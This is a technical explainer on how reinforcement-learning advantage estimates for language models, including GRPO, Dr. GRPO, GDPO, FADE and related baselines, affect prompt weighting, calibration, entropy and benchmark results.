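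Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with solve rates measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. They assumed that the scores of right and wrong answers differ by the same amount on every problem. In the large-group limit, problems with solve rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent receive 13.9 percent of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 percent under GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, they received 14.3 percent under Dr. GRPO and 17.0 percent under GRPO.

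That simulation trained 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own single parameter, for 150 steps. The mean solve rate on the hardest quarter of prompts reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. GRPO's larger steps may explain some of this lead, because dividing by σ at least doubles every update when rewards are 1 and 0. The prompts shared no parameters, so improving on one could not make another worse, as it can in a language model.

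The original Dr. GRPO experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by the spread either, because Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Dr. GRPO preserved accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter when training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems. The change in length probably comes from removing the division by length, which in GRPO weakens the push against each token of a long wrong answer.

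### What happens when a reward model sees almost no difference?

A learned reward model gives graded scores, which may be almost the same for different answers to one prompt. Suppose four answers receive 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. After the division, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as if the scores had been 0, 1, 2 and 3. Differences too small for the reward model to judge reliably then have as much influence as large ones.

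*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyzes the division by treating each score as true quality plus random noise. For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 across a prompt's answers, noise makes up 1 percent of the variance in their scores. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, noise makes up 80 percent. Without the division, the average squared advantage is about 80 times smaller on the second prompt than on the first, so the second prompt's mostly random signal does little harm. With the division, the average squared advantage is the same on both prompts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related bound, in which the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

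The 2025 study tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. Language models judged the answers on both benchmarks. The number of distinct answers per prompt also rose slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28, although the untrained model gave 5.28. In mathematics training with rewards of 1 and 0, removing the division made little difference.

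Even an automatic reward can contain noise. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and documents, with rewards estimated from samples. The estimates had a variance of about 0.00001, but when all answers in a group were equally good, dividing by the spread raised it to 1. Training improved substantially when the team still subtracted the group mean but stopped dividing by the spread.

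Secondary rewards can cause the same problem. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong and the rewards differ only by a small bonus for brevity. Dividing by the spread then gives the shortest wrong answer a full-sized positive advantage.

The division also treats all scores in a group alike, even when some are less reliable than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO with learned reward models and proposes accounting for each score's uncertainty.

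### Are group-relative advantages biased?

Groups with identical rewards provide no learning signal, so some systems discard them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) showed that the mean reward in each remaining group is a biased estimate of the solve rate.

When a prompt has a solve rate of 0.1 and answers are sampled in groups of eight, all eight answers are wrong in 43 percent of groups. Each remaining group has at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125, and the average of these means is 0.176. The baseline in these groups is therefore too high by 0.076 on average, and the average advantage is too low by the same amount. At a solve rate of 0.9, the remaining groups have an average mean of 0.824, so the error has the opposite sign. At a solve rate of 0.5, the average error is zero.

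Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little credit to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. With a solve rate of 0.1, a correct answer has an average advantage of 0.79 instead of the exact 0.9. But nearly all of this gap comes from including the answer's own reward in the group mean, which multiplies the advantage by a harmless factor of 7/8. Discarding unanimous groups hardly affects correct answers to a hard prompt, because their groups almost always contain wrong answers too.

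The result is also consistent with the proof that a baseline preserves the average update, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero to that average. Averaged over all groups, Dr. GRPO's update is still exactly 7/8 of the gradient of the solve rate, and Yang and colleagues note that the group mean is unbiased before any selection.

The balance between prompts depends on how a system replaces the discarded groups. If it fills the batch with other prompts drawn at random, the balance stays the same on average. If it keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, a prompt with a solve rate of 0.1 gets 1.76 times as much weight, while one with a solve rate of 0.5 gains less than 1 percent.

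Dividing by σ does not remove the bias, because σ is computed from the same selected groups. At a solve rate of 0.1, the exact standardized advantage of a correct answer is 0.9/0.3 = 3, but the estimate from a group of eight cannot exceed 2.65.

Yang and colleagues correct the advantages by tracking the model's recent accuracy and giving more weight to prompts that are hard relative to it. This improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Since the average update was already correct up to a constant, the benefit may come from emphasizing hard prompts rather than from removing a bias.

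### Why does the division make forecasts overconfident?

If a prompt has a fixed correct answer, dividing rewards by their spread changes how much the prompt counts in training but not which answer is best. The division can also change the best answer when the outcome is random, as in forecasting.

Suppose a model states a probability q that an event will happen, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This reward is a proper scoring rule, which means the average reward is highest when q is the true probability. Let the true probability be 0.8, with the group's forecasts clustered tightly around it.

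Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the model's forecast, q, is also 0.8. If the event happens, the reward is log q, and raising q increases it at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is log(1 − q), and raising q lowers it at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5. If rewards aren't divided by their spread, the average rate of change is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so the forecast stays at the true probability.

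All forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so the spread of their rewards is four times as large when the event does not happen. Dividing by the spread cancels that factor. The two outcomes then push the forecasts equally hard in opposite directions, but the event happens with probability 0.8, so the average push is toward higher probabilities and proportional to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The division has removed the extra penalty for a confident miss, which kept the forecasts honest.

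In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this effect and tested it in two experiments. In the first, a simulation, a minimal model learned the probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories. In the second, Qwen3-4B learned to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell, with rewards based on recorded laboratory results. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

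| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67 |

In the simulation, GRPO pushed every forecast to the lowest available probability when the true probability was below one half, and to the highest when it was above. Accuracy barely dropped because it depends only on which side of one half a forecast is on, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

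In October 2026, *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues) extended the theory to events with more than two possible outcomes. In large groups, dividing rewards by their spread has the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaling the results to sum to one. In the example above, the apparent target is 0.94 instead of 0.8. Once the forecasts reach 0.94, the target moves to 0.98, so the error compounds. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

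Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. They compared training with and without dividing rewards by their spread under two proper scoring rules, the logarithmic score and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Under each rule, the division made forecasts progressively worse on both scores but did not significantly change the accuracy of the top choice. The forecasts became too extreme, and the decline was mainly in how well their probabilities matched actual frequencies.

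Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also dropped the division by spread and report that this worked better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, they trained models to state confidence that matches how consistently the models give the same answer.

### When does removing the division do harm?

In *GDPO* (January 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The reward was the sum of a format score of 0 or 1 and a score from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the call. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent, on a tool-use benchmark.

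| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls almost as well, but it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A more specific reason may be that the two rewards have different scales.

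Suppose half the answers to one prompt have the right format and all are equally correct. Without dividing by the spread, their advantages are ±0.5. If all the answers to another prompt have the same format, but half earn 3 for correctness and half earn −3, their advantages are ±3. The second prompt then has six times the influence of the first, only because the designers scored correctness on a wider scale. With the division, both prompts have advantages of ±1, so the format reward on the first has as much influence as the correctness reward on the second.

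In tool calling, the size of the reward differences was largely a matter of units, so removing it helped the model learn both skills. In the forecasting and reward-model results, the size carries information that the division removes, because a surprising outcome should count for more and a near tie between two reward-model scores should count for less. When each response gets a single reward of 1 or 0, the spread depends only on the group's success rate, so the division only changes the weight of each prompt.

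GDPO handles mixed rewards by standardizing each one separately within the group, adding the results, and then standardizing the sums over the whole batch. Suppose a group has two answers, and one earns both pass-or-fail rewards while the other earns neither. GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if they differed in only one reward. GDPO gives them +2 and −2 before the batch step.

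GDPO also did better than GRPO when Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, GDPO scored 29.4 percent and exceeded the limit in 6.5 percent of answers, compared with 23.1 and 10.8 percent for GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8 percent but exceeded the limit in 91.5 percent of answers. These rewards came from exact checks. If one of them were a noisy learned score, GDPO would still magnify small differences between nearly tied answers.

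### What if an answer's reward depends on the rest of the group?

Subtracting the group mean can also change the objective. It is normally harmless because an answer's reward has no effect on the rewards of the others. Some newer rewards break this condition, such as a bonus for differing from the other answers to the same prompt. The baseline then depends on the sampled answer, which violates Williams's requirement.

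In November 2026, Gao, Shi and colleagues analyzed this case in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They found that for a group of K answers, the average update follows each answer's own reward plus α times its effect on the other answers' rewards. To raise the group's average reward, α should be +1, but subtracting the group mean makes it −1/(K − 1), so training favors answers that lower the others' rewards.

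With two answers per prompt, subtracting the group mean can cancel the diversity bonus. Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8 and the reward triples if they differ. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. In both cases each answer's reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Larger groups preserve only part of the bonus. For a simple bonus based on pairs of answers, the update keeps one third of the bonus's proper weight with four answers and three sevenths with eight, and the share stays below one half at any group size. Dividing by the standard deviation does not restore a canceled bonus.

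Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for what it adds to the group:

Aₖ = R(group) − (K/(K − 1)) × R(group without answer k),

where R is the total reward of a set of answers. The second term does not depend on answer k, so it is a valid baseline. With only two answers, a single remaining answer has nothing to differ from, and the method instead estimates the baseline from that answer and the rest of the batch.

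In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was trained to reproduce the distribution of human answers to survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA. Each question had two samples, and rewards were not divided by their standard deviation. The squared error was 0.20 before training. GRPO raised it to 0.49 by putting nearly all probability on the majority answer, as the theory had predicted, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

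The problem is most serious in small groups. For rewards that multiply quality by diversity, no coefficient on the diversity term makes GRPO match the correct update exactly. With the best coefficient tested, GRPO reached on average 11 percent of the optimal objective with two answers, 89 percent with four, and 96 percent with eight. Team-GRPO avoids this tuning, but its variance is 1.1 to 2.1 times that of the leave-one-out method in groups of four or more.

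## How much weight should failures get relative to successes?

The group mean gives successes and failures equal total weight, which is a sound default. Extra weight on successes makes a model's answers less varied, while extra weight on failures does the opposite. The latter seems to help mainly when answers would otherwise lose their variety during training. Every training experiment in this section uses tasks with automatic checks.

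Dividing by the spread of rewards changes how much each prompt counts but keeps successes and failures balanced within each prompt. Decugis and colleagues at Meta and Inria examine both choices in the paper that introduced FADE in July 2026 (revised in December).

### Which prompts, and which sign?

These methods use an advantage of the form c(p)(r − b), where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The factor c(p) sets the weight of a prompt with solve rate p, and the baseline b sets the balance between successes and failures. Successes are pushed up with total weight c(1 − b)p, and failures are pushed down with total weight cb(1 − p). In on-policy training, the average gradient for a prompt is c times the gradient of its solve rate, whatever b is.

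The table gives both pushes for a hard prompt (p = 0.25) and an easy one (p = 0.75). MaxRL divides the centered reward by the group mean, and the Power method multiplies it by a power of the failure rate.

| Method | c | b | Up and down, hard prompt | Up and down, easy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 1 | 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0.75, 0 |
| Failures only | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25 |
| Fixed baseline of ½ | 1 | ½ | 0.13, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.13 |
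| Dr. GRPO | 1 | p | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | p | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| MaxRL | 1/p | p | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Power, α = 2 | 1 − p | p | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| AsymGRPO, δ = ½ | 1 + p | 2p/(1 + p) | 0.19, 0.38 | 0.19, 0.38 |

A fixed baseline of ½ gives failures three times the total weight of successes on the hard prompt, and successes three times the weight of failures on the easy one. The effect of a constant offset from the group mean, as in Asymmetric REINFORCE, also varies with the solve rate. With the baseline 0.1 above the mean, the total upward push on successes is 0.20 and the downward push on failures is 0.30 at a solve rate of 0.5, but these fall to 0 and 0.10 at a solve rate of 0.9. An experiment that moves the baseline therefore changes the balance by different amounts on prompts with different solve rates.

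AsymGRPO avoids this by starting from the centered reward and dividing only the negative advantages by a constant δ, so the ratio of total upward to total downward push is δ on every prompt. With δ = ½ and two correct answers out of eight, each success keeps its advantage of 0.75, but each failure's advantage drops from −0.25 to −0.5, so the eight advantages sum to −1.5 instead of zero.

The isolation is slightly imperfect because δ also changes c. With δ = ½, c rises from 1 on the hardest prompts to 2 on the easiest, which shifts some weight toward easy prompts.

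### What happened when the balance changed?

Decugis and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B and CWM 32B, an open coding model, on competitive programming problems. They also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on software engineering tasks that allow up to 128 turns. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and 0 otherwise. Groups held 8 or 16 answers. They used contest mathematics only to test how well the coding models' skills transferred.

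Entropy after a fixed number of steps varied with the ratio of positive to negative advantages. When successes had more total weight, entropy collapsed. Responses within each group then received the same reward, which left the model with little to learn from. The collapse resembles the committal behavior of bandit policies with low baselines. When failures had more weight, entropy rose, but the model drifted and its early gains faded.

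The best balance depended on the model and the test. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, the 7B model solved 35.7 percent of problems on a single attempt when trained with AsymGRPO (δ = ½) and 37.4 percent when trained with Dr. GRPO. On AIME 2024, it scored 43.1 percent with AsymGRPO and 37.9 percent with Dr. GRPO. Both gaps are about as large as the reported standard deviations.

A variant of the Power method favors successes on hard prompts and failures on easy ones. On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored about the same with the variant as with the balanced version (41.1 percent against 41.8), but the 32B model scored 70.3 percent with the variant against 41.2. The variant also weights prompts differently, so the balance between successes and failures may not explain the whole gap. Decugis and colleagues conclude that favoring failures helps only while a model's successes are of low quality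 and its entropy is collapsing, and that equal weight is otherwise best.

Noise alone is only a weak reason to favor successes. The least noisy δ equals the average squared score of failures divided by that of successes. Failures tended to contain less likely tokens, which increases their squared scores, as does extra length. If failures have twice the squared score of successes, the least noisy choice is δ = 2, which halves the weight of failures. Using equal weights instead increases the average squared size of the update by at most 12.5 percent.

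### Why does Adam lift tokens that the model never sampled?

The balance between failures and successes changes entropy even though it does not change the direction of a prompt's average gradient. Decugis and colleagues propose that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, causes this by dividing each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Because this rescaling happens at every step, before the updates average out, two baselines with the same average gradient can produce different average updates.

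The argument concerns the model's output layer, which computes each token's logit by multiplying the hidden embedding by that token's weights (its unembedding).

1. An update on a sampled token with advantage a moves every other token's logit in the opposite direction, in proportion to a times that other token's probability.
2. A token j that appears nowhere in the batch receives only the side effects of other tokens' updates. If its probability πⱼ and the hidden embedding are roughly the same at every position, these side effects add up to −m πⱼ h̄, where m is the sum of all the advantages and h̄ is the typical hidden embedding.
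3. If the advantages sum to zero, this gradient vanishes. If failures have more weight, m is negative and the gradient raises the logits of all unsampled tokens together.
4. Under plain gradient descent the rise is proportional to πⱼ, so it is tiny for a rare token. Over many steps it also cancels against the few in which the model does sample the token.
5. Adam enlarges small but consistent gradients. In the limiting case where the optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient, every weight moves by the full learning rate, however rare the token is.

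Suppose that m is −2, the hidden embedding is the single number 1, and two unsampled tokens have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001. Plain gradient descent changes the first token's weight by 0.002 times the learning rate and the second's by 0.000002 times the learning rate. The sign-based optimizer changes both by the full learning rate.

Qwen 2.5 7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so a small, uniform increase in the probability of the unlikely ones can noticeably raise entropy. When successes have more weight, m is positive and the same mechanism lowers the probability of the unlikely tokens. The squeezing effect is a different phenomenon, in which the gradient that lowers an output's probability itself moves probability to the most likely output.

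The trained parameters fit this account. In runs with unbalanced weights, the dominant component of the output layer's change moved more than 99.9 percent of tokens in the same direction. In a 7B run with δ = 0.3, the output layer made up about 97 percent of the size of the total parameter change, compared with under 10 percent in balanced runs. At 32B, its share was only 4.0 percent with unbalanced weights and 0.7 percent with balanced weights. Larger models may be less susceptible, but the unbalanced 32B run also used a much milder δ of 0.8.

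The proof is exact only for the sign-based limit of Adam. In simulations of a realistic setting, the team found the same behavior for tokens that the model samples very rarely. The theory predicts the direction of the entropy change but not its size. Stale answers might also contribute, because the coding runs allowed answers up to 30 steps old. In off-policy training, a high baseline pushes the model away from the sampler's answers even without Adam, although these runs used clipped importance ratios.

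### How does FADE adjust both parts?

FADE, short for Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy, changes c and b as training proceeds. For a group with mean reward r̄, the advantage is

(1 − r̄)^(α − 1) × (r − r̄), divided by δ if r is below r̄,

where α = (1 − p̂)/p̂ and δ = 1 + Ĥ − H*, limited to the range from 0.3 to 1. Here p̂ and Ĥ are running averages of the solve rate and the entropy over recent batches, and H* is a target entropy, usually about half the starting value.

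The exponent α directs training toward prompts of typical difficulty, since the weight p(1 − p)^α is greatest when p equals p̂. These are hard problems early in training and easier ones as the model improves. The rationale for this shift is that problems still unsolved are probably noisy or out of reach. The divisor δ stays at 1 until entropy falls below the target, and then gives failures extra weight.

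Suppose the average solve rate is 0.25, the entropy is 0.6 and its target is 1. Then α is 3 and δ is 0.6. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, each success gets 0.75² × 0.75 = 0.42 and each failure gets −0.75² × 0.25/0.6 = −0.23. Without the entropy correction, each failure would get −0.14.

The next table shows results on LiveCodeBench v6. Pass@k is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, so pass@100 reflects variety as well as accuracy.

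| Method | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 29.4 | 55.8 | not reported | not reported |
| AsymGRPO, δ = ½ | 35.7 | 60.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Power, α = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

FADE's lead over the best fixed method is small for pass@1 and clearer for pass@100. On the previous version of the benchmark, the 7B model did as well with the Power method as with FADE, but FADE took 30,000 steps instead of 50,000. On AIME 2024, however, the 32B model reached 64.6 percent with FADE, below the 70.3 percent it reached with the unbalanced Power variant.

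Removing δ from FADE let entropy collapse, and removing α reduced diversity. A fixed schedule fitted to the values from a successful run also did worse on pass@10 and pass@100, so reacting to the current run seems to matter.

Dr. GRPO changes the solve rate fastest on prompts the model solves about half the time, and most of the software tasks were harder than that. Easy tasks therefore improved more than hard ones, and extra attempts at a task helped less than they had before training. Power with α = 2 largely avoided this.

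FADE also complicates the explanation based on Adam. With a target entropy of 1, the output layer eventually accounted for 67 percent of the 7B model's weight change, mostly in one direction, much like in the unbalanced runs. Yet this setting performed best on coding. A concentrated change in the output layer is therefore a sign that successes and failures are weighted unevenly, but it doesn't reliably indicate a worse model.

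### Can a model learn from failures alone?

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH using only the wrong answers, only the correct ones, or both. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256. In the last row, correct answers count one tenth as much as wrong ones.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2, 96.9 | 6.1, 46.7 | 41.0, 100 |
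| GRPO | 76.3, 95.5 | 10.3, 50.0 | 61.7, 97.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 43.3 | 62.6, 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7, 96.9 | 10.0, 53.3 | 60.9, 100 |
| Successes at one tenth | 76.6, 96.7 | 10.6, 56.7 | 62.0, 97.5 |

Training on failures alone raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did and did not reduce pass@256. Training on successes alone lowered pass@256 on all three benchmarks. Entropy stayed near its original level with failures only, fell gradually with GRPO, and fell rapidly with successes only, which matches the pattern that Decugis and colleagues later found.

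Some of the differences are small. On AIME 2025, failures-only training beat GRPO by just one of the 30 problems at 256 attempts. The drop on MATH with successes-only training is stronger evidence.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the fact that lowering the probability of a wrong answer shifts probability to the model's next most plausible answers. This penalty also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas training on successes keeps raising the probability of correct answers even after the model has mastered a problem. They recommend down-weighting successes when the starting model is already strong. Giving successes one tenth the weight of failures is equivalent to using a fixed baseline of 0.91 with rewards of 1 and 0, so failures get more total weight on every prompt with a solve rate below 0.91. Decugis and colleagues predict that entropy would eventually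 drift upward in long runs of this kind.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues reported no such advantage for failures. They replaced GRPO's group mean with a baseline of 0, which keeps only successes, or 1, which keeps only failures. With 8 or 1,024 science problems, both versions reached about the same pass@1 as standard GRPO. The researchers point out that theory predicts this for large batches, because the baseline does not change the average gradient.

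The two studies mostly agree about pass@1. In the table above, the pass@1 scores for GRPO, training on successes only and training on failures only are within about two points of each other. The large differences appear when the model gets many attempts, but Rahman and colleagues' comparison is based on pass@1.

One real conflict remains. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its explicit reasoning mode switched off, training on successes alone did not improve it and made it clearly worse on two benchmarks. Failures only and GRPO both raised its MATH pass@1 to about 94 percent. Several differences in design could explain why successes alone worked in one study and not in the other:

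- **Freshness of the answers.** Rahman and colleagues trained strictly on-policy. Zhu and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 prompts at a time and split them into smaller batches for several updates, so most updates used slightly stale answers. With stale answers the baseline affects the average update, and clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.
- **Choice of problems.** Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. Zhu and colleagues used all of MATH, including many problems that their models already solved reliably. On those, a baseline of 0 keeps reinforcing familiar answers, while a baseline of 1 does almost nothing.
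- **Subject and model.** A downward push helps only if the model's next guesses are good. Qwen models have seen a great deal of mathematics, so their next guesses on MATH may be better than those of other models or in other subjects.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The Adam effect could also make the two kinds of training differ even with fresh answers, but a change in entropy does not necessarily change pass@1.

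### Baselines that react to the group

Three further methods move the baseline according to the rewards in the group.

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the group mean with the median as the baseline, because a single extreme reward affects the median much less. The method samples one extra answer to make the group size odd, then drops the median answer, whose advantage is zero. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 78.9 to 83.5 percent for groups of two (not counting the extra answer) and from 81.3 to 84.0 percent for groups of four, but made no difference for groups of eight.

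Kim's explanation is that the mean of a small group is noisy and can give an answer's advantage the wrong sign. This can happen with graded rewards, but when rewards are only 1 or 0, the mean of a group with both lies between them, so no sign can reverse. The median of such a group equals the more common reward. As Decugis and colleagues point out, the method then learns only from successes on hard prompts and only from failures on easy ones.

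The extra answer may explain much of the gain. A group of three answers contains both a success and a failure 1.5 times as often as a group of two, whatever the solve rate, so more prompts provide a signal. Adding a ninth answer to a group of eight helps much less. The published formula also divides by the rewards' median distance from their median. With pass-or-fail rewards and an odd number of answers, that distance is zero, so the divisor is just the small constant added to prevent division by zero. The advantages can then become very large, so the method changes their size as well as the balance between successes and failures.

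GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer if its reward is above the group mean. Suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 10, a correct answer should get at least 6, and a group receives 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2, so GRPO raises the probability of the answer that got 3. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by using the larger of the group mean and a minimum acceptable reward as the baseline. With a minimum of 6, the best wrong answer gets an advantage of −3 instead of +1. Once the group mean exceeds the minimum, the method is the same as GRPO.

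Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions in coding or mathematics. When tested on the subject they weren't trained on, models trained with CoRPO did better than those trained with GRPO. Garg and colleagues argue that GRPO reinforces failures. But in on-policy training, favoring the least bad answer is correct on average, because it takes probability from worse ones. Any benefit from CoRPO must therefore come from small samples, stale answers or the optimizer. With pass-or-fail rewards and a minimum baseline of 0.5, a prompt with a solve rate of 0.2 has a total upward push of 0.1 on correct answers and a total downward push of 0.4 on failures, so Decugis and colleagues expect entropy to rise on hard prompts.

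**Subgroup offsets.** In November 2026, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, adjusted the baseline for answers that follow different solution strategies. For each problem the model first proposes strategies, and training uses four of them with eight answers each. The baseline is

group mean + λ × (strategy mean − group mean).

If half of all answers succeed but one strategy succeeds 75 percent of the time, that strategy's baseline is 0.575 at λ = 0.3 and 0.425 at λ = −0.3. A positive λ shifts the comparison toward answers that use the same strategy. A negative λ, which the team calls Contrast, gives more credit to answers from successful strategies. The advantages still sum to zero over the whole group, so the method changes which successes and failures count more without changing the overall balance.

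On four sets of contest problems, Contrast raised average pass@16 by 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 2.6 for Olmo3-7B-Base, compared with the same strategy-based training at λ = 0. Average pass@1 rose by 1.0 and 0.2 points, respectively. The pass@16 gains over ordinary GRPO without strategies were smaller, at 1.7 points for Qwen and 0.5 for Olmo, because asking for strategies lowered accuracy by itself. Olmo's pass@1 was about 2 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. When Zhou and colleagues assigned the offsets to the wrong strategies, results fell below those with λ = 0.

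The model receives the strategy before it writes the answer, so the strategy acts as part of the prompt. In on-policy training, the offset therefore leaves the average gradient essentially unchanged. Lower noise probably doesn't explain Contrast's gains, because a negative λ moves the baseline away from each strategy's own mean. Small batches, repeated updates on the same answers and the optimizer are more plausible causes, but the experiments don't distinguish among them.

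### What may differ with a learned preference reward?

All these results depend on knowing which answers succeeded. Decugis and colleagues assume every reward is 1 or 0. They say their split into upward and downward pushes extends to graded rewards, but not to objectives that also depend on the policy's own probabilities, such as DPO or training with a KL penalty.

A learned reward has no natural zero, so a minimum acceptable reward of 6 could be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. If developers first center the rewards within each prompt, a "failure" is only an answer that scores below the average for that prompt. If all eight answers sampled for a prompt are good, extra weight on failures pushes the below-average ones down harder even though they are good.

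When a reward model orders answers better than it grades them, training can use the answers' ranks instead of their rewards. *G3PO* (2026) describes GOPO, which gives the best answer an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. Five answers get +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, whatever their rewards are. The advantages always sum to zero, but a near tie in reward counts as much as a large difference. GRPO has the same weakness because it divides by the spread of the rewards.

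Training only on failures is probably riskier with preferences than with answers that can be checked. It relies on the alternatives being better than the answer being penalized, and on the penalty stopping once the model no longer makes the mistake. Neither is certain when the rejected answer was only slightly worse than the preferred one. Variety may also be less useful. A checker can pick the one correct program out of 100 attempts, but a chat user usually sees a single answer, so a gain in pass@100 may be worth little in chat.

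The Adam effect should carry over more directly, because the argument depends on the sum of the advantages, not on the source of the rewards. A preference run that uses a fixed baseline could raise or lower the probability of rare tokens as the average reward moves past that baseline. A KL penalty would resist this drift, but the experiments with 7B and 32B models did not use one.
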